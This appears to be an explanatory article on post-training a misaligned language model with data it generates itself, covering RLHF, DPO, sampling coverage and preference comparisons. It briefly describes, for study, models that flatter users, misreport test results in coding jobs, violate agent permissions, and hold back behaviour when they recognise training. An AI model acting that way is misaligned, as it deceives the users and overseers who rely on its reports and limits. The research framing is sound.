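# Correcting a misaligned model with data it generates itself

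## The training loop and why it looks circular

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text from the internet and other sources, then turn it into an assistant through further stages of training, called post-training. Much of post-training uses the model's own output. The model answers a batch of prompts, a person or an automated system scores the answers, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the model behaved badly to begin with, the developers are correcting it with data it generated itself.

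### One round of the loop

Given a prompt x, the model assigns each possible complete answer y a probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that maps situations to actions. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. A *misaligned initial policy* is a starting model that, on some class of prompts, behaves in ways its developers or users would reject on reflection.

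Later work followed a recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that hired labellers had written. Next they sampled several answers to each prompt, had labellers rank them, and trained a *reward model*, a second network that outputs a number predicting how well a labeller would like an answer. Then they had the policy, the model being trained to answer prompts, respond to more prompts and used reinforcement learning to increase the reward its answers received. The last two steps can repeat, with labellers comparing answers from the current best policy to train a new reward model and then a new policy.

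This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the human labellers. That model can be the policy itself, which compares its own answers against a *constitution*, a written set of principles such as "choose the less harmful response". Whatever does the scoring or comparing is the *judge*, and the choice of judge determines what the loop optimises for. Ouyang and colleagues stated that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, and they made no claim about human values in general.

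Training is *on-policy* when the answers come from the current model and *off-policy* when they come from any other source, including an earlier copy of the model. Self-generated data therefore become off-policy as training changes the model. On-policy training works on the mistakes the model makes, while off-policy data can contain good behaviour that the model would hardly ever produce unaided.

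RLHF is now one of several training stages. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it between imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Lambert also warns that RLHF needs a strong starting model and some limit on optimisation, because the reward is at best a stand-in for what people want.

### What the update aims at

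Judges often compare answers instead of scoring them. A *preference pair* is two answers to one prompt with a label for the better one. The usual bridge from such labels to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]))

A gap of zero means a coin toss, and a gap of one means about 73% for the better answer.

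Once there is a reward r(x,y), RLHF looks for a new policy q that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(q ‖ π), with y drawn from q.

The first term is the average reward, and the second is the *KL penalty*. KL(q ‖ π) is the average, over answers from q, of log(q/π). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets how strongly that divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the answers it learned from, and the penalty preserves variety. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

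The penalised problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) takes two lines. Rewritten in terms of π*, the objective becomes −β · KL(q ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The second part does not depend on q, and the first is never above zero and reaches zero only at q = π*. The formula is much older than language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory.

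Suppose a user asks the model for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model has only two possible answers. It flatters the user with probability 0.9 and points out the flaw with probability 0.1. The judge gives the candid answer a reward of 1 and the flattering answer 0. With β = 1, the formula raises the candid answer's weight to 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27 and leaves the flattering answer's weight at 0.9, so the candid answer's probability is 23% after rescaling. It is 45% with β = 0.5 and 86% with β = 0.25. In general, the formula multiplies the candid answer's odds by exp(reward gap/β).

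Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the starting policy is misaligned, then the prior is flawed, and the penalty that preserves fluent writing also preserves the flattery. The reward can also favour the wrong answer. If the judge had scored flattery higher by the same margin, candour would have dropped from 10% to 1.5% at β = 0.5. If it had scored both answers equally, candour would have stayed at 10%.

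Repeating the round has a similar effect to lowering β. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse a loop in which a judge picks one answer from a batch, favouring higher rewards, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. When the batches are very large, each round multiplies every answer's probability by exp(r) and rescales, so t rounds are equivalent to one penalised optimisation from the same starting model with β = 1/t. One, two and four rounds of the business-plan example therefore again give 23%, 45% and 86%. This assumes that the judge stays fixed, which isn't true when the policy being trained is also the judge.

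Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives β log(π*/π) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels and the labels can train the policy directly. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

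−log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π(y_l|x)] )

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), π_θ the policy in training and π the frozen starting policy. Each step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, hardest on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. In the method's basic outline the starting policy writes both answers, so the data are self-generated, though they become off-policy as soon as training moves the model.

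### Three flawed starts

"Misaligned" covers conditions that respond to this loop in very different ways.

A model has a *conduct flaw* if it can tell good answers from bad and gives bad ones anyway. Pretraining could plausibly produce this flaw. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. Developers want a model to represent the misconception, but they certainly do not want the model to assert it in half its answers on the subject. A network that has learned to reproduce text can do both. The flattering model has a conduct flaw if it picks the candid answer over the flattering one whenever it sees them side by side.

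A *local flaw* shows up only in some situations. For example, a model might be honest in ordinary conversation but misreport test results at the end of long programming jobs. Its judgement may be fine, but a training loop that uses only ordinary conversation never produces the misreporting, so the judge has nothing to penalise. Zhao and colleagues describe a related gap in off-policy training, which can miss errors that arise only partway through text the model has written itself.

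With a *judgement flaw*, the model evaluates by the wrong standard. It may judge flattery to be better than candour, or it may have acquired an aim its developers never intended and give verdicts that serve that aim. The cause can also be more ordinary. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) suggests that a constitution stressing "authenticity" or "not being preachy" could tilt a model's verdicts against safety without anyone noticing.

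One model can have all three flaws on different subjects.

### The puzzle

Young describes a dilemma that arises when the policy is its own judge. If the model already recognised harmful answers, why did it produce them? If it did not, how can its verdicts teach it anything? The second question reflects the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing data cannot add information about a subject beyond what the data already held. In a closed loop, the samples, the scores and the updated weights are all functions of the old weights and some random numbers, so together they cannot hold more information about what is good than the old weights did.

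The theorem is correct, but it limits what a model contains, whereas the complaint against a misaligned model concerns what it does. A compass with its poles reversed carries as much information about north as a sound one, and a traveller who knows of the reversal can still navigate by it. Young answers the dilemma similarly, arguing that language models can know things without acting on them, so training can bring into use what the weights already encode. That answer fits a conduct flaw. It offers much less for a judgement flaw, because the model is then like a traveller who doesn't know the compass is reversed and can't find out from the needle alone.

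Few loops are fully closed. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process that runs without continuing human annotation, which still allows teacher models, reward models and automatic checkers. People also chose the prompts and wrote the principles. Anyone claiming that a model corrected itself should therefore list the outside inputs.

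### Where a correction can enter

The barest closed loop samples answers from the policy and trains the policy to imitate them, with no filtering and no scores. Imitation moves the model's parameters along ∇log π(y|x), the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of the sampled answer. The average of that direction over the policy's own samples is exactly zero. The probabilities of all answers sum to one whatever the parameters are, so their gradients sum to zero:

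Σ ∇π(y|x) = 0

Calculus gives ∇π = π · ∇log π, a step that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as the likelihood-ratio trick. Substituting it in,

Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = E[∇log π(y|x)] = 0

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimisation from an online course, names this the expected grad-log-prob lemma.

In the business-plan example, suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of candour, controls the policy. Imitating a candid sample raises that parameter by 0.9, and imitating a flattering sample lowers it by 0.1. A tenth of the samples are candid and the rest are flattering, so the changes cancel on average (0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0). Giving every sample the same reward multiplies this average by a constant, so it stays zero.

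The result concerns averages and small steps, but a real batch is finite, so chance also matters. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses a two-outcome model that is refitted each round to n of its own samples. The expected probability of each outcome stays constant, but random variation eventually leaves the model producing only one outcome, and it never recovers the other. An outcome that starts at probability p has probability p of being the one that remains. If a model starts out flattering 90% of the time and candid 10% of the time, unfiltered imitation would therefore have a 90% chance of ending in pure flattery and a 10% chance of ending in pure candour. These odds match the starting habits, so the process corrects nothing on average. The drift can be slow. With 100 samples a round, the paper's bound gives the candid answer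 at least a 63% chance of still being present after ten rounds.

In general, the average update is E[w(y) ∇log π(y|x)], where the answers y are drawn from a distribution μ and each has a weight w(y). This is zero if μ is the policy itself and w is constant, so a systematic push requires a different μ or a varying w. If a judge weights the policy's samples by the earlier rewards, 1 for candour and 0 for flattery, the average push becomes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in favour of candour.

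Young derives the general version. For a small update, the change in average goodness is about 1/β times the covariance between an answer's true goodness and the judge's score, taken over the starting policy's answers. A self-judging model with a conduct flaw has a positive covariance and improves. With a judgement flaw, the covariance can be zero or negative, in which case the same procedure has no effect or makes the model worse. For a local flaw, the covariance may be positive on the training prompts, but that doesn't establish what happens on the prompts where the flaw appears.

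A direction can enter the loop at four points:

- **Selection.** A judge filters, weights or ranks the policy's own samples, so that w varies. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats imitation of filtered samples as reward-weighted training. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), a recent method of this type, a prompt on which every sample fails produces no update at all.
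- **Changed sampling.** The answers come from the same model under different settings. The resulting push need not be a good one: squaring and rescaling the probabilities, a common way to make output less random, would take flattery from 90% to about 99% of the training data.
- **Added context.** The model answers, or rewrites its answers, with an instruction or a set of principles in view, then trains to give the results without it. If a request for candour raised the candid share of samples to 60%, the average push in the example would be 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.5.
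- **An outside signal.** People, a different model, or a test with a definite result supply scores or better answers. Only this last route can bring in information about what is good that neither the weights nor the instructions already held.

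## Good behaviour must be sampled before reward can strengthen it

A judge that filters or ranks the policy's own answers can choose only among answers the policy produces. The exact solution of the penalised objective does not reflect this limit, because it multiplies the odds of a good answer by the same factor whether that answer starts at one in ten or one in a million. A real language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to compute that solution, so training approximates it with samples, which may not include a rare good answer.

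### What the update is made of

The simplest method, called REINFORCE, samples n answers from the current policy and changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = η · (1/n) Σ r(x,yᵢ) ∇log π(yᵢ|x)

where η is the step size. This is a *policy gradient*, estimated from a batch. Every term in the sum belongs to an answer in the batch. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, point out the consequence for rewards of 1 and 0: the estimate is zero unless the batch contains a correct answer.

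A popular variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and replaces each reward with an *advantage*, the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If only one of eight answers succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38, so a single success has a strong effect. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

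A behaviour with probability p is absent from a group of eight answers with probability (1−p)⁸. At p = 0.5%, it is absent from 96% of groups, and at 3.5%, from 75%. The candid answer in the business-plan example, at 10%, is absent from 43%. Li and Shi (2026) stress in *RLVP* that a group in which every answer succeeds also has no contrast. If a model behaves badly in only 0.5% of its answers, 96% of groups therefore contain nothing for the judge to penalise.

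Larger batches reduce the number of empty groups, but progress is still slow when candour starts out rare. In the two-answer example, the average push on the log-odds of candour is p(1−p), which is nearly proportional to p when p is small. With small steps, a model that starts at 0.5% candour takes about six times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 3.5%.

*Coverage* is the probability that the starting policy already gives to the wanted behaviour. Huang and colleagues measure it by its reciprocal, the average number of samples needed to find a best answer:

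C = E[1 / π(best answers | x)], averaged over prompts x

A low C means good coverage. The hardest prompts dominate the average. If a model is candid 50% of the time on half of the prompts and 0.5% of the time on the rest, C is the average of 2 and 200, or 101.

### Raising and suppressing the starting probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, manipulated coverage directly. The target behaviour was simply to produce one particular film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. They made two altered versions of each of four models from the open Qwen family. For the raised version, they trained the model to imitate film lines, with the target making up 20% of the examples. For the suppressed version, they trained the model away from the target. They then applied reinforcement learning with a *sparse reward*,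 given only for the complete quotation, with a deduction for extra text.

| Model | Version | Target rate before | Target rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | raised | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | unmodified | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | raised | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | raised | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% |
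| Qwen2-1.5B | raised | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% |

All four suppressed versions started and ended at 0.00%. Size did not compensate for missing coverage. The largest model started at zero and did not improve, while the smallest rose from 8% to 92.5%. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps, then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

The model that started at 0.48% increased its rate about twentyfold, to 10%, so Clay and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as having failed entirely. It did not master the behaviour within the training run, as expected from the arithmetic of empty groups. The zeros mean no hits in 10,000 samples, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.03%.

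The 3.5% figure is not a general threshold either. On a second task, a competition mathematics problem, the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded in 3.9% of attempts before training and only 10.2% after training with sparse reward. A version whose initial success rate had been raised to 26.6% reached 85.9%.

Models trained on maths problems often plateau for a long time and then suddenly succeed. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, trained a model repeatedly on the same 1,024 problems, with eight attempts at each. In failed attempts on problems that it later solved, the model was more uncertain about the next token near the start of its answer than in failed attempts on problems that it never solved. They then changed the training to penalise failures with more uncertain openings more heavily when all eight attempts failed. This raised the share of problems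 solved at least once in 256 attempts by 10.0 and 6.6 percentage points on two competition sets.

A good answer that the model never samples can still gain probability indirectly, because penalising a sampled failure shifts probability to other answers. But if each answer has its own parameter, the update raises the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, so the likely ones gain most. For example, penalising flattery might produce evasive answers long before it produces candid ones. Real networks share parameters between answers, so rewarding a good answer to one prompt can also make good answers to another more likely, but the model must first sample a good answer to some prompt.

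### Partial credit

A *dense reward* gives partial credit for getting closer to the target. For the quotation, Clay and colleagues used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the target. They set the reward to 1 minus the ratio of that distance to the length of the longer text. With this reward, the model that had gone from 0.48% to 10.0% under sparse reward reached 48.8%.

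Training on the mathematics problem used a *process reward*, which scores intermediate steps. A second language model checked each solution for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The correct final answer, 117, earned the full reward of 1. Repetitive reasoning and bad formatting lowered the score. The unmodified model went from 3.9% to 92.2%, slightly better than the version already trained on the correct answer. Its solutions combined partial steps differently from the solution used in that training.

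In experiments by Clay and colleagues, dense reward rescued models that started with success rates of 0.48% and 3.9%, but the model that started at 0.31% reached only 7%, and none of the models that started at a measured zero ever produced the target under either reward. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour the starting model almost never produces. In the mathematics task, the suppressed model's average reward climbed to about 0.6 while its success rate stayed at zero. A solution can earn at most 0.6 without the right answer, because the five milestones add up to 0.6 and the known near miss, 118, also earns 0.6. Partial credit brought the model close to a solution, but the model still had to sample the last step before reward could strengthen it.

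Partial credit can also make results worse. On the quotation task, the raised version of Qwen3-1.7B did worse with dense reward than with sparse reward, probably because edit distance gives a near copy almost as much reward as an exact one. Both dense rewards also required someone to know the target in advance.

### What random rewards strengthen

If sampling matters this much, a model might improve even when the judge's scores are unrelated to its behaviour. Clay and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward with a random number between 0 and 1.

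Training this way on 100 mathematics prompts made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at mathematics. Training on 10,000 varied chat prompts instead barely improved its score on one mathematics benchmark and lowered it on another. OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not benefit in either case. After training on 100 mathematics prompts, its score on a school mathematics test fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and instruction following scores dropped by only two or three points. When it was trained on 10,000 mixed prompts, all three scores collapsed around step 400, as its output became much more random.

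Clay and colleagues explain the narrow case by how often the model gives each answer. It samples its most likely answers most often, so those answers collect the most chance reward, and repetition on a few prompts entrenches them. This helps if the likely answers are right, as Qwen's tended to be in mathematics. But frequency cannot be the whole mechanism, because a random reward has the same average for every answer and so, on average, doesn't push the model towards any of them. The change must come from chance drift in finite batches or from whatever the training algorithm adds to the plain gradient. The kind of drift that Suresh and colleagues analysed does usually end in the model's most common habit.

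If a misaligned model improves after training, the judge's verdicts may not be the cause. A control run with shuffled or random verdicts can test whether they are. If the flaw is the model's most common behaviour, training on a narrow set of prompts with an uninformative judge is likely to strengthen it.

### The barrier at the edge of the base model

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how the cost of learning depends on coverage. Their model is simple enough to permit theorems. It holds the network's internal features fixed and trains only a final layer of weights w, so the probability of the next token yᵢ is proportional to

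exp( ⟨w, φ(x, y₁…yᵢ)⟩ )

where φ is the fixed feature vector, of length at most 1, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. Each prompt has exactly one correct answer, which is N tokens long, and each token comes from a vocabulary of size k. The *margin* assumption is that some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct next token at least γ above every other token, provided the tokens before it are correct. A larger γ makes the task easier. The reward is 1 for the complete correct answer and 0 for anything else.

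For each training prompt, the learner tries the current policy once. If the answer is wrong, it draws more answers, half of them from the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) and half uniformly at random, until one is correct or it reaches a preset limit. To bring the average error down to ε, this procedure needs a number of reward queries of order

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here α describes the base model's weak end: on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the correct answer a probability of at least α.

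One term comes from the roughly 1/(γ²ε) prompts the learner works through, each of which takes at least one query. The other comes from the roughly 1/γ² prompts it gets wrong, each of which takes up to about 1/α extra draws. With γ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 11,000 queries. Lowering α to 0.001 raises this to 110,000. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no other algorithm with the same access can do much better.

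The barrier appears when the base model is no better than random guessing on its hardest prompts. Then 1/α becomes kᴺ, the number of possible answers. In a synthetic experiment with k = 32 and N = 128, kᴺ exceeds 10¹⁹². Four of the 32 prompt types started with a probability below 10⁻¹² for the correct answer. After 4,000 training steps with outcome rewards, that probability was still about zero for those four, while prompts that started with higher probabilities had improved. A better pretraining method does not remove the barrier in general, because any method can leave the hardest prompts at the level of random guessing when there are too few labelled examples to reach error ε directly.

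Step-by-step rewards avoid it. Suppose the learner can check after every token whether the answer is correct so far. The situation then resembles a combination lock that clicks when each dial is right. A silent lock with N dials of k positions may take kᴺ attempts, but a clicking lock takes at most N·k, which is 4,096 in the experiment. The query count becomes, again up to logarithmic factors,

(N · min(1/α′, k) + 1/ε) / γ²

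where α′ is the base model's probability for the correct next token, at the hardest position and again on all but a fraction ε of prompts. It now matters only that the model can find each next step. In the experiment, the average probability of the correct answer on the four hopeless prompt types did rise under this reward.

These worst-case results assume a linear model, a unique correct answer and an error-free process reward. They explain why the suppressed models in the quotation experiment stayed at zero, but they do not predict how many samples a real model needs to learn honesty.

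### Coverage can collapse during training

Even if a model samples the good answer at the start, training can make that answer less likely. Suppose the business-plan model has a third option, a vague and tactful reply. It flatters with probability 0.2, is vague with probability 0.7 and is candid with probability 0.1, and the judge gives these answers rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. The average reward is 0.66. If each answer has its own parameter, REINFORCE changes that parameter by η · π(y) · (r(y) − 0.66). With η = 1, the parameter for the candid answer rises by 0.034, the one for the vague answer rises by 0.098 and the one for flattery falls by 0.132. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the candid answer's probability has fallen from 10% to 9.8%, although it has the highest reward. The average reward has risen to 0.69, so a developer watching only the reward curve would miss this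 drop.

This happens because each answer's update scales with how often the policy gives it, so a common answer that is good enough gains probability faster than a rare one that is better.

Huang and colleagues prove that the effect can be extreme. They construct a case with a single prompt in which the starting model needs at most six samples on average to find the best answer. REINFORCE first makes that answer exponentially rare, even with exact gradients in place of samples. C reaches a value that grows like exp(c/√ε), for some constant c, before the reward comes within ε of the best possible, and training then plateaus for a correspondingly long time. The reward rises steadily while coverage is collapsing. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this, because the penalty must be weak to allow the improvement, and a weak penalty counteracts the collapse strongly only after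 the best answer has almost vanished.

Their remedy is to make the current policy the new reference model in each round and use a strong KL penalty to keep training close to it. If training solved every round exactly, the rounds would compound like those in Ferbach and colleagues' loop, and the probability of the best answer would never fall. In the three-answer example, one exact round with β = 1 raises candour from 10% to 13%. After t exact rounds, the average reward is within β · log(C)/t of the maximum, where C is calculated for the starting model.

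Real training solves each round only approximately. Huang and colleagues show that if the errors are small enough, then on most prompts every policy in training gives the best answers at least half the probability the starting model gave them. For policies with fixed features and a linear final layer, the number of gradient steps for a version of this method grows roughly as 1/ε³, while plain REINFORCE can take exponentially many.

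The theorem assumes the reward is correct, so it leaves out a risk of using resets on a misaligned model. Because resets remove the anchor to the starting model, a judge that favours flattery could reduce the policy's candour as much as a sound judge could increase it.

### Raising the probability with instructions

Since coverage depends on the prompt, changing the prompt can raise it. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) applies this to mathematics. The model generates eight answers to each problem, five with a different piece of general advice in each prompt, such as looking for a symmetry, and three with no advice. Reinforcement learning strengthens the answers that succeed with the advice present. A second term in the objective trains the model to give the correct answers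 without the advice, which is a filtered form of context distillation.

With Qwen3-1.7B, the method averaged 25.6% accuracy on held-out problems, against 24.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning, a relative gain of 5%. The 4B model showed no gain (34.5% against 36.1%, with wide variation between runs). Dilkes and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Before any training, the advice raised the small model's coverage from 51.2% to 54.4% but lowered the larger model's from 63.3% to 55.8%. Measuring coverage with and without the advice takes little compute and shows whether the advice helps the model produce correct answers it can learn from. Filtering out wrong answers also mattered. In a single run that distilled them too, accuracy fell 12.9% below ordinary training.

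*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that control robots. A second model examines where the robot fails and rewrites the prompt. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the occasional successes, even on tasks where the original policy never succeeded.

Instructions may be more useful for conduct than for mathematics, because asking a model to be candid is easier than writing an instruction that solves a problem. Suppose a model is candid in 0.5% of its answers without instructions, but in 60% when asked to be candid. Adding that request to one of the eight samples in each group cuts the share of groups with no candid answer from 96% to 39%.

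### From quotations and sums to conduct

The experiments with film lines, competition problems and synthetic sequences did not test values. The sampling arithmetic still applies to values, since it doesn't depend on what the behaviour is, but the exponential barrier probably applies less often. A sum has one answer and the quotation had one wording, but there are thousands of ways to tell a user that a business plan has a serious flaw, and coverage is their combined probability. Many flawed models also behave well part of the time already. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a study of agents working under restricted permissions, the untrained model completed its task without a violation in 72.9% of attempts. It already produced both good and bad behaviour, so reward could strengthen either. Training that rewarded completion and penalised violations raised the rate to 91.7%, while training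 on task reward alone cut it to 25.0%.

Sometimes a model can easily produce the good behaviour, but the situation that calls for it is hard to reach. Misreporting test results late in a long programming job is a local flaw of this kind. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *MiRL*, restart a coding agent just before a recorded misstep and let it continue from there. They reward it only if the task's tests pass and a separate model confirms that it avoided the misstep. On unseen starting points of the same kind, the agent repeated the targeted misbehaviours 43% to 57% less often. However, someone must find the missteps first, and the method cannot reach a flaw in situations missing from the training prompts. More generally, if a model recognises training and holds a behaviour back, its training samples don't represent what it does elsewhere.

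Partial credit is easier to define for some kinds of conduct than for mathematics. Li and Shi argue that software can often detect a forbidden action, such as deleting files without permission, even when it cannot measure an agent's progress. Penalties for such actions can give different scores to eight attempts that all failed at the task. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, adding these penalties cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. Task success did not clearly change, but it was only around 10% in both cases. A penalty alone taught agents to do nothing, so the full method kept the task reward and also gave credit for the compliant action. It began with a few scripted examples of compliance so that the policy would sample that action.

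Partial credit can be harder to define for honesty or fairness. An answer that uses most of the same words as a candid one but omits the fatal flaw in a business plan may mislead the user more than open flattery does. A reward for resemblance would still score it highly, much as edit distance rewards a near copy of a quotation. Li and Shi prefer fixed rules partly because a learned judge of compliance gives the policy something new to exploit. However, fixed rules cover only the misconduct that someone has specified.

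## What comparisons between two flawed answers can teach

Reward can strengthen a good answer only after the model has sampled it. But if a judge marks one bad answer as better than another, the difference between them may point towards good answers that appear nowhere in the data.

### One pair, step by step

Suppose the business-plan model has four possible answers, numbered from least to most candid. Answer 0 praises the plan without reservation, answer 1 praises it but hints at a problem, answer 2 buries the fatal flaw among minor ones, and answer 3 says plainly that the flaw is fatal. The model gives each answer 25% of the time. In the only training pair, answer 1 is labelled better than answer 0, though both are bad.

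Suppose also that training can change a single parameter θ, which starts at zero and makes the probability of answer k proportional to exp(kθ). The rescaling terms cancel in the DPO loss, which leaves

loss = −log σ(βθ)

At θ = 0, the loss is log 2, about 0.69, and its slope is −β/2, so gradient descent raises θ. Once θ reaches 0.5, the probabilities of the four answers are 10.2%, 16.7%, 27.6% and 45.5%. The plainly candid answer has gained the most probability, although it was not one of the two answers compared.

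Imitating answer 1 would have made the model worse. The slope of that answer's log-probability is 1 minus the model's average candour of 1.5, or −0.5, so imitation lowers θ. Imitation pulls the model towards the example's level of candour, whereas the comparison moves it in the direction of the difference between the two answers.

The gain depends on the answers sharing a parameter. If each answer had its own, the DPO step would raise answer 1's parameter, lower answer 0's and leave the other two unchanged.

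### Weak pairs that improved a stronger model

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) first tested the idea by counting bold section headings in a model's answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, used an average of 5.9. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. DPO with the preference reversed gave an average of 1.1, and DPO on pairs in which both answers had three headings gave 6.1.

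They then measured general ability by average score on standard benchmarks (eight for the Llama models, eleven for Tülu, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI).

| Model trained | Preferred over rejected answers | Before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Better over worse answers, all from weaker models | 57.8 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B | The same pairs | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B | Its own over Llama 3B's | 63.9 | 64.3 |
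| Llama 8B | Llama 3B's over its own | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| Tülu 8B | Llama 3B's over Llama 1B's | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Tülu 8B | Qwen 1.5B's over Qwen 0.5B's | 57.2 | 59.3 |
| Tülu 8B | Qwen 3B's over Qwen 1.5B's | 57.2 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 8B | Tülu's standard preference data | 57.2 | 63.0 |

Imitating the preferred answers in the first two rows cut the scores to 54.0 and 56.1. For the standard data in the last row, GPT-4o ranked answers from much larger models. In the other Tülu rows, the larger model's answer was counted as the better one without anyone judging the answers. That rule matched GPT-4o's judgments for 80.5% of the best-performing pairs.

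Part of the gain in the best result, which used pairs from Qwen 3B, could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. Qwen 3B averaged 57.5, about the same as Tülu, but scored 63.1 on competition mathematics against Tülu's 31.2. The pairs from Qwen 1.5B are clearer evidence. That model averaged only 45.8 and scored 66.2 on school mathematics, yet its answers helped raise Tülu's score on the same test from 76.0 to 79.8.

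A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which the difference between two weak teachers helps a student. The student, the teachers and the correct rule, θ*, are all linear classifiers, represented by directions in d-dimensional space. Training the student to prefer teacher c's labels to teacher r's moves it along θ_c − θ_r, where θ_c and θ_r are the teachers' directions, scaled to length 1. If teacher c is more accurate, this difference points partly towards θ*, however poor both teachers are. The rest of the difference is error, which hurts the student only to the extent that it lines up with errors the student already makes. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so they do little harm. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs help once d exceeds 2,000.

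Self-generated data break the assumption of unrelated errors. If the student θ₀ supplies the preferred labels itself, the theorem's condition for improvement reduces to

cos(θ₀, θ_r) · cos(θ₀, θ*) > cos(θ_r, θ*)

If their errors were unrelated, a student that is right 80% of the time and a teacher that is right 70% of the time would agree on about 66% of cases, but the condition requires at least 76%. The rejected answers must therefore contain the student's errors in a stronger form. Otherwise, the student moves away from a teacher that is mostly right. A smaller model from the same family plausibly meets this condition, which may be why Llama 8B gained from preferring its own answers to Llama 3B's.

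An answer from a generally better model can also be worse on a particular value. Training Tülu to prefer Qwen 3B's answers over Qwen 1.5B's lowered its average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest that this happened because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B (57.6 against 71.1). This cannot be the whole explanation, because Tülu's score also fell, to 82.0, with pairs that preferred Llama 3B over Llama 1B, even though Llama 3B is the harder of the two to jailbreak. It fell to 79.1 with the standard data, which used the same prompts.

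### Random label errors shrink the signal

Let p be the probability that a sound judge prefers the candid answer, and suppose each label then flips at random with probability ε. The observed probability is

p̃ = (1−ε)p + ε(1−p)

Define the preference margin as the probability of preferring candour minus the probability of preferring flattery. Then

2p̃ − 1 = (1−2ε)(2p − 1)

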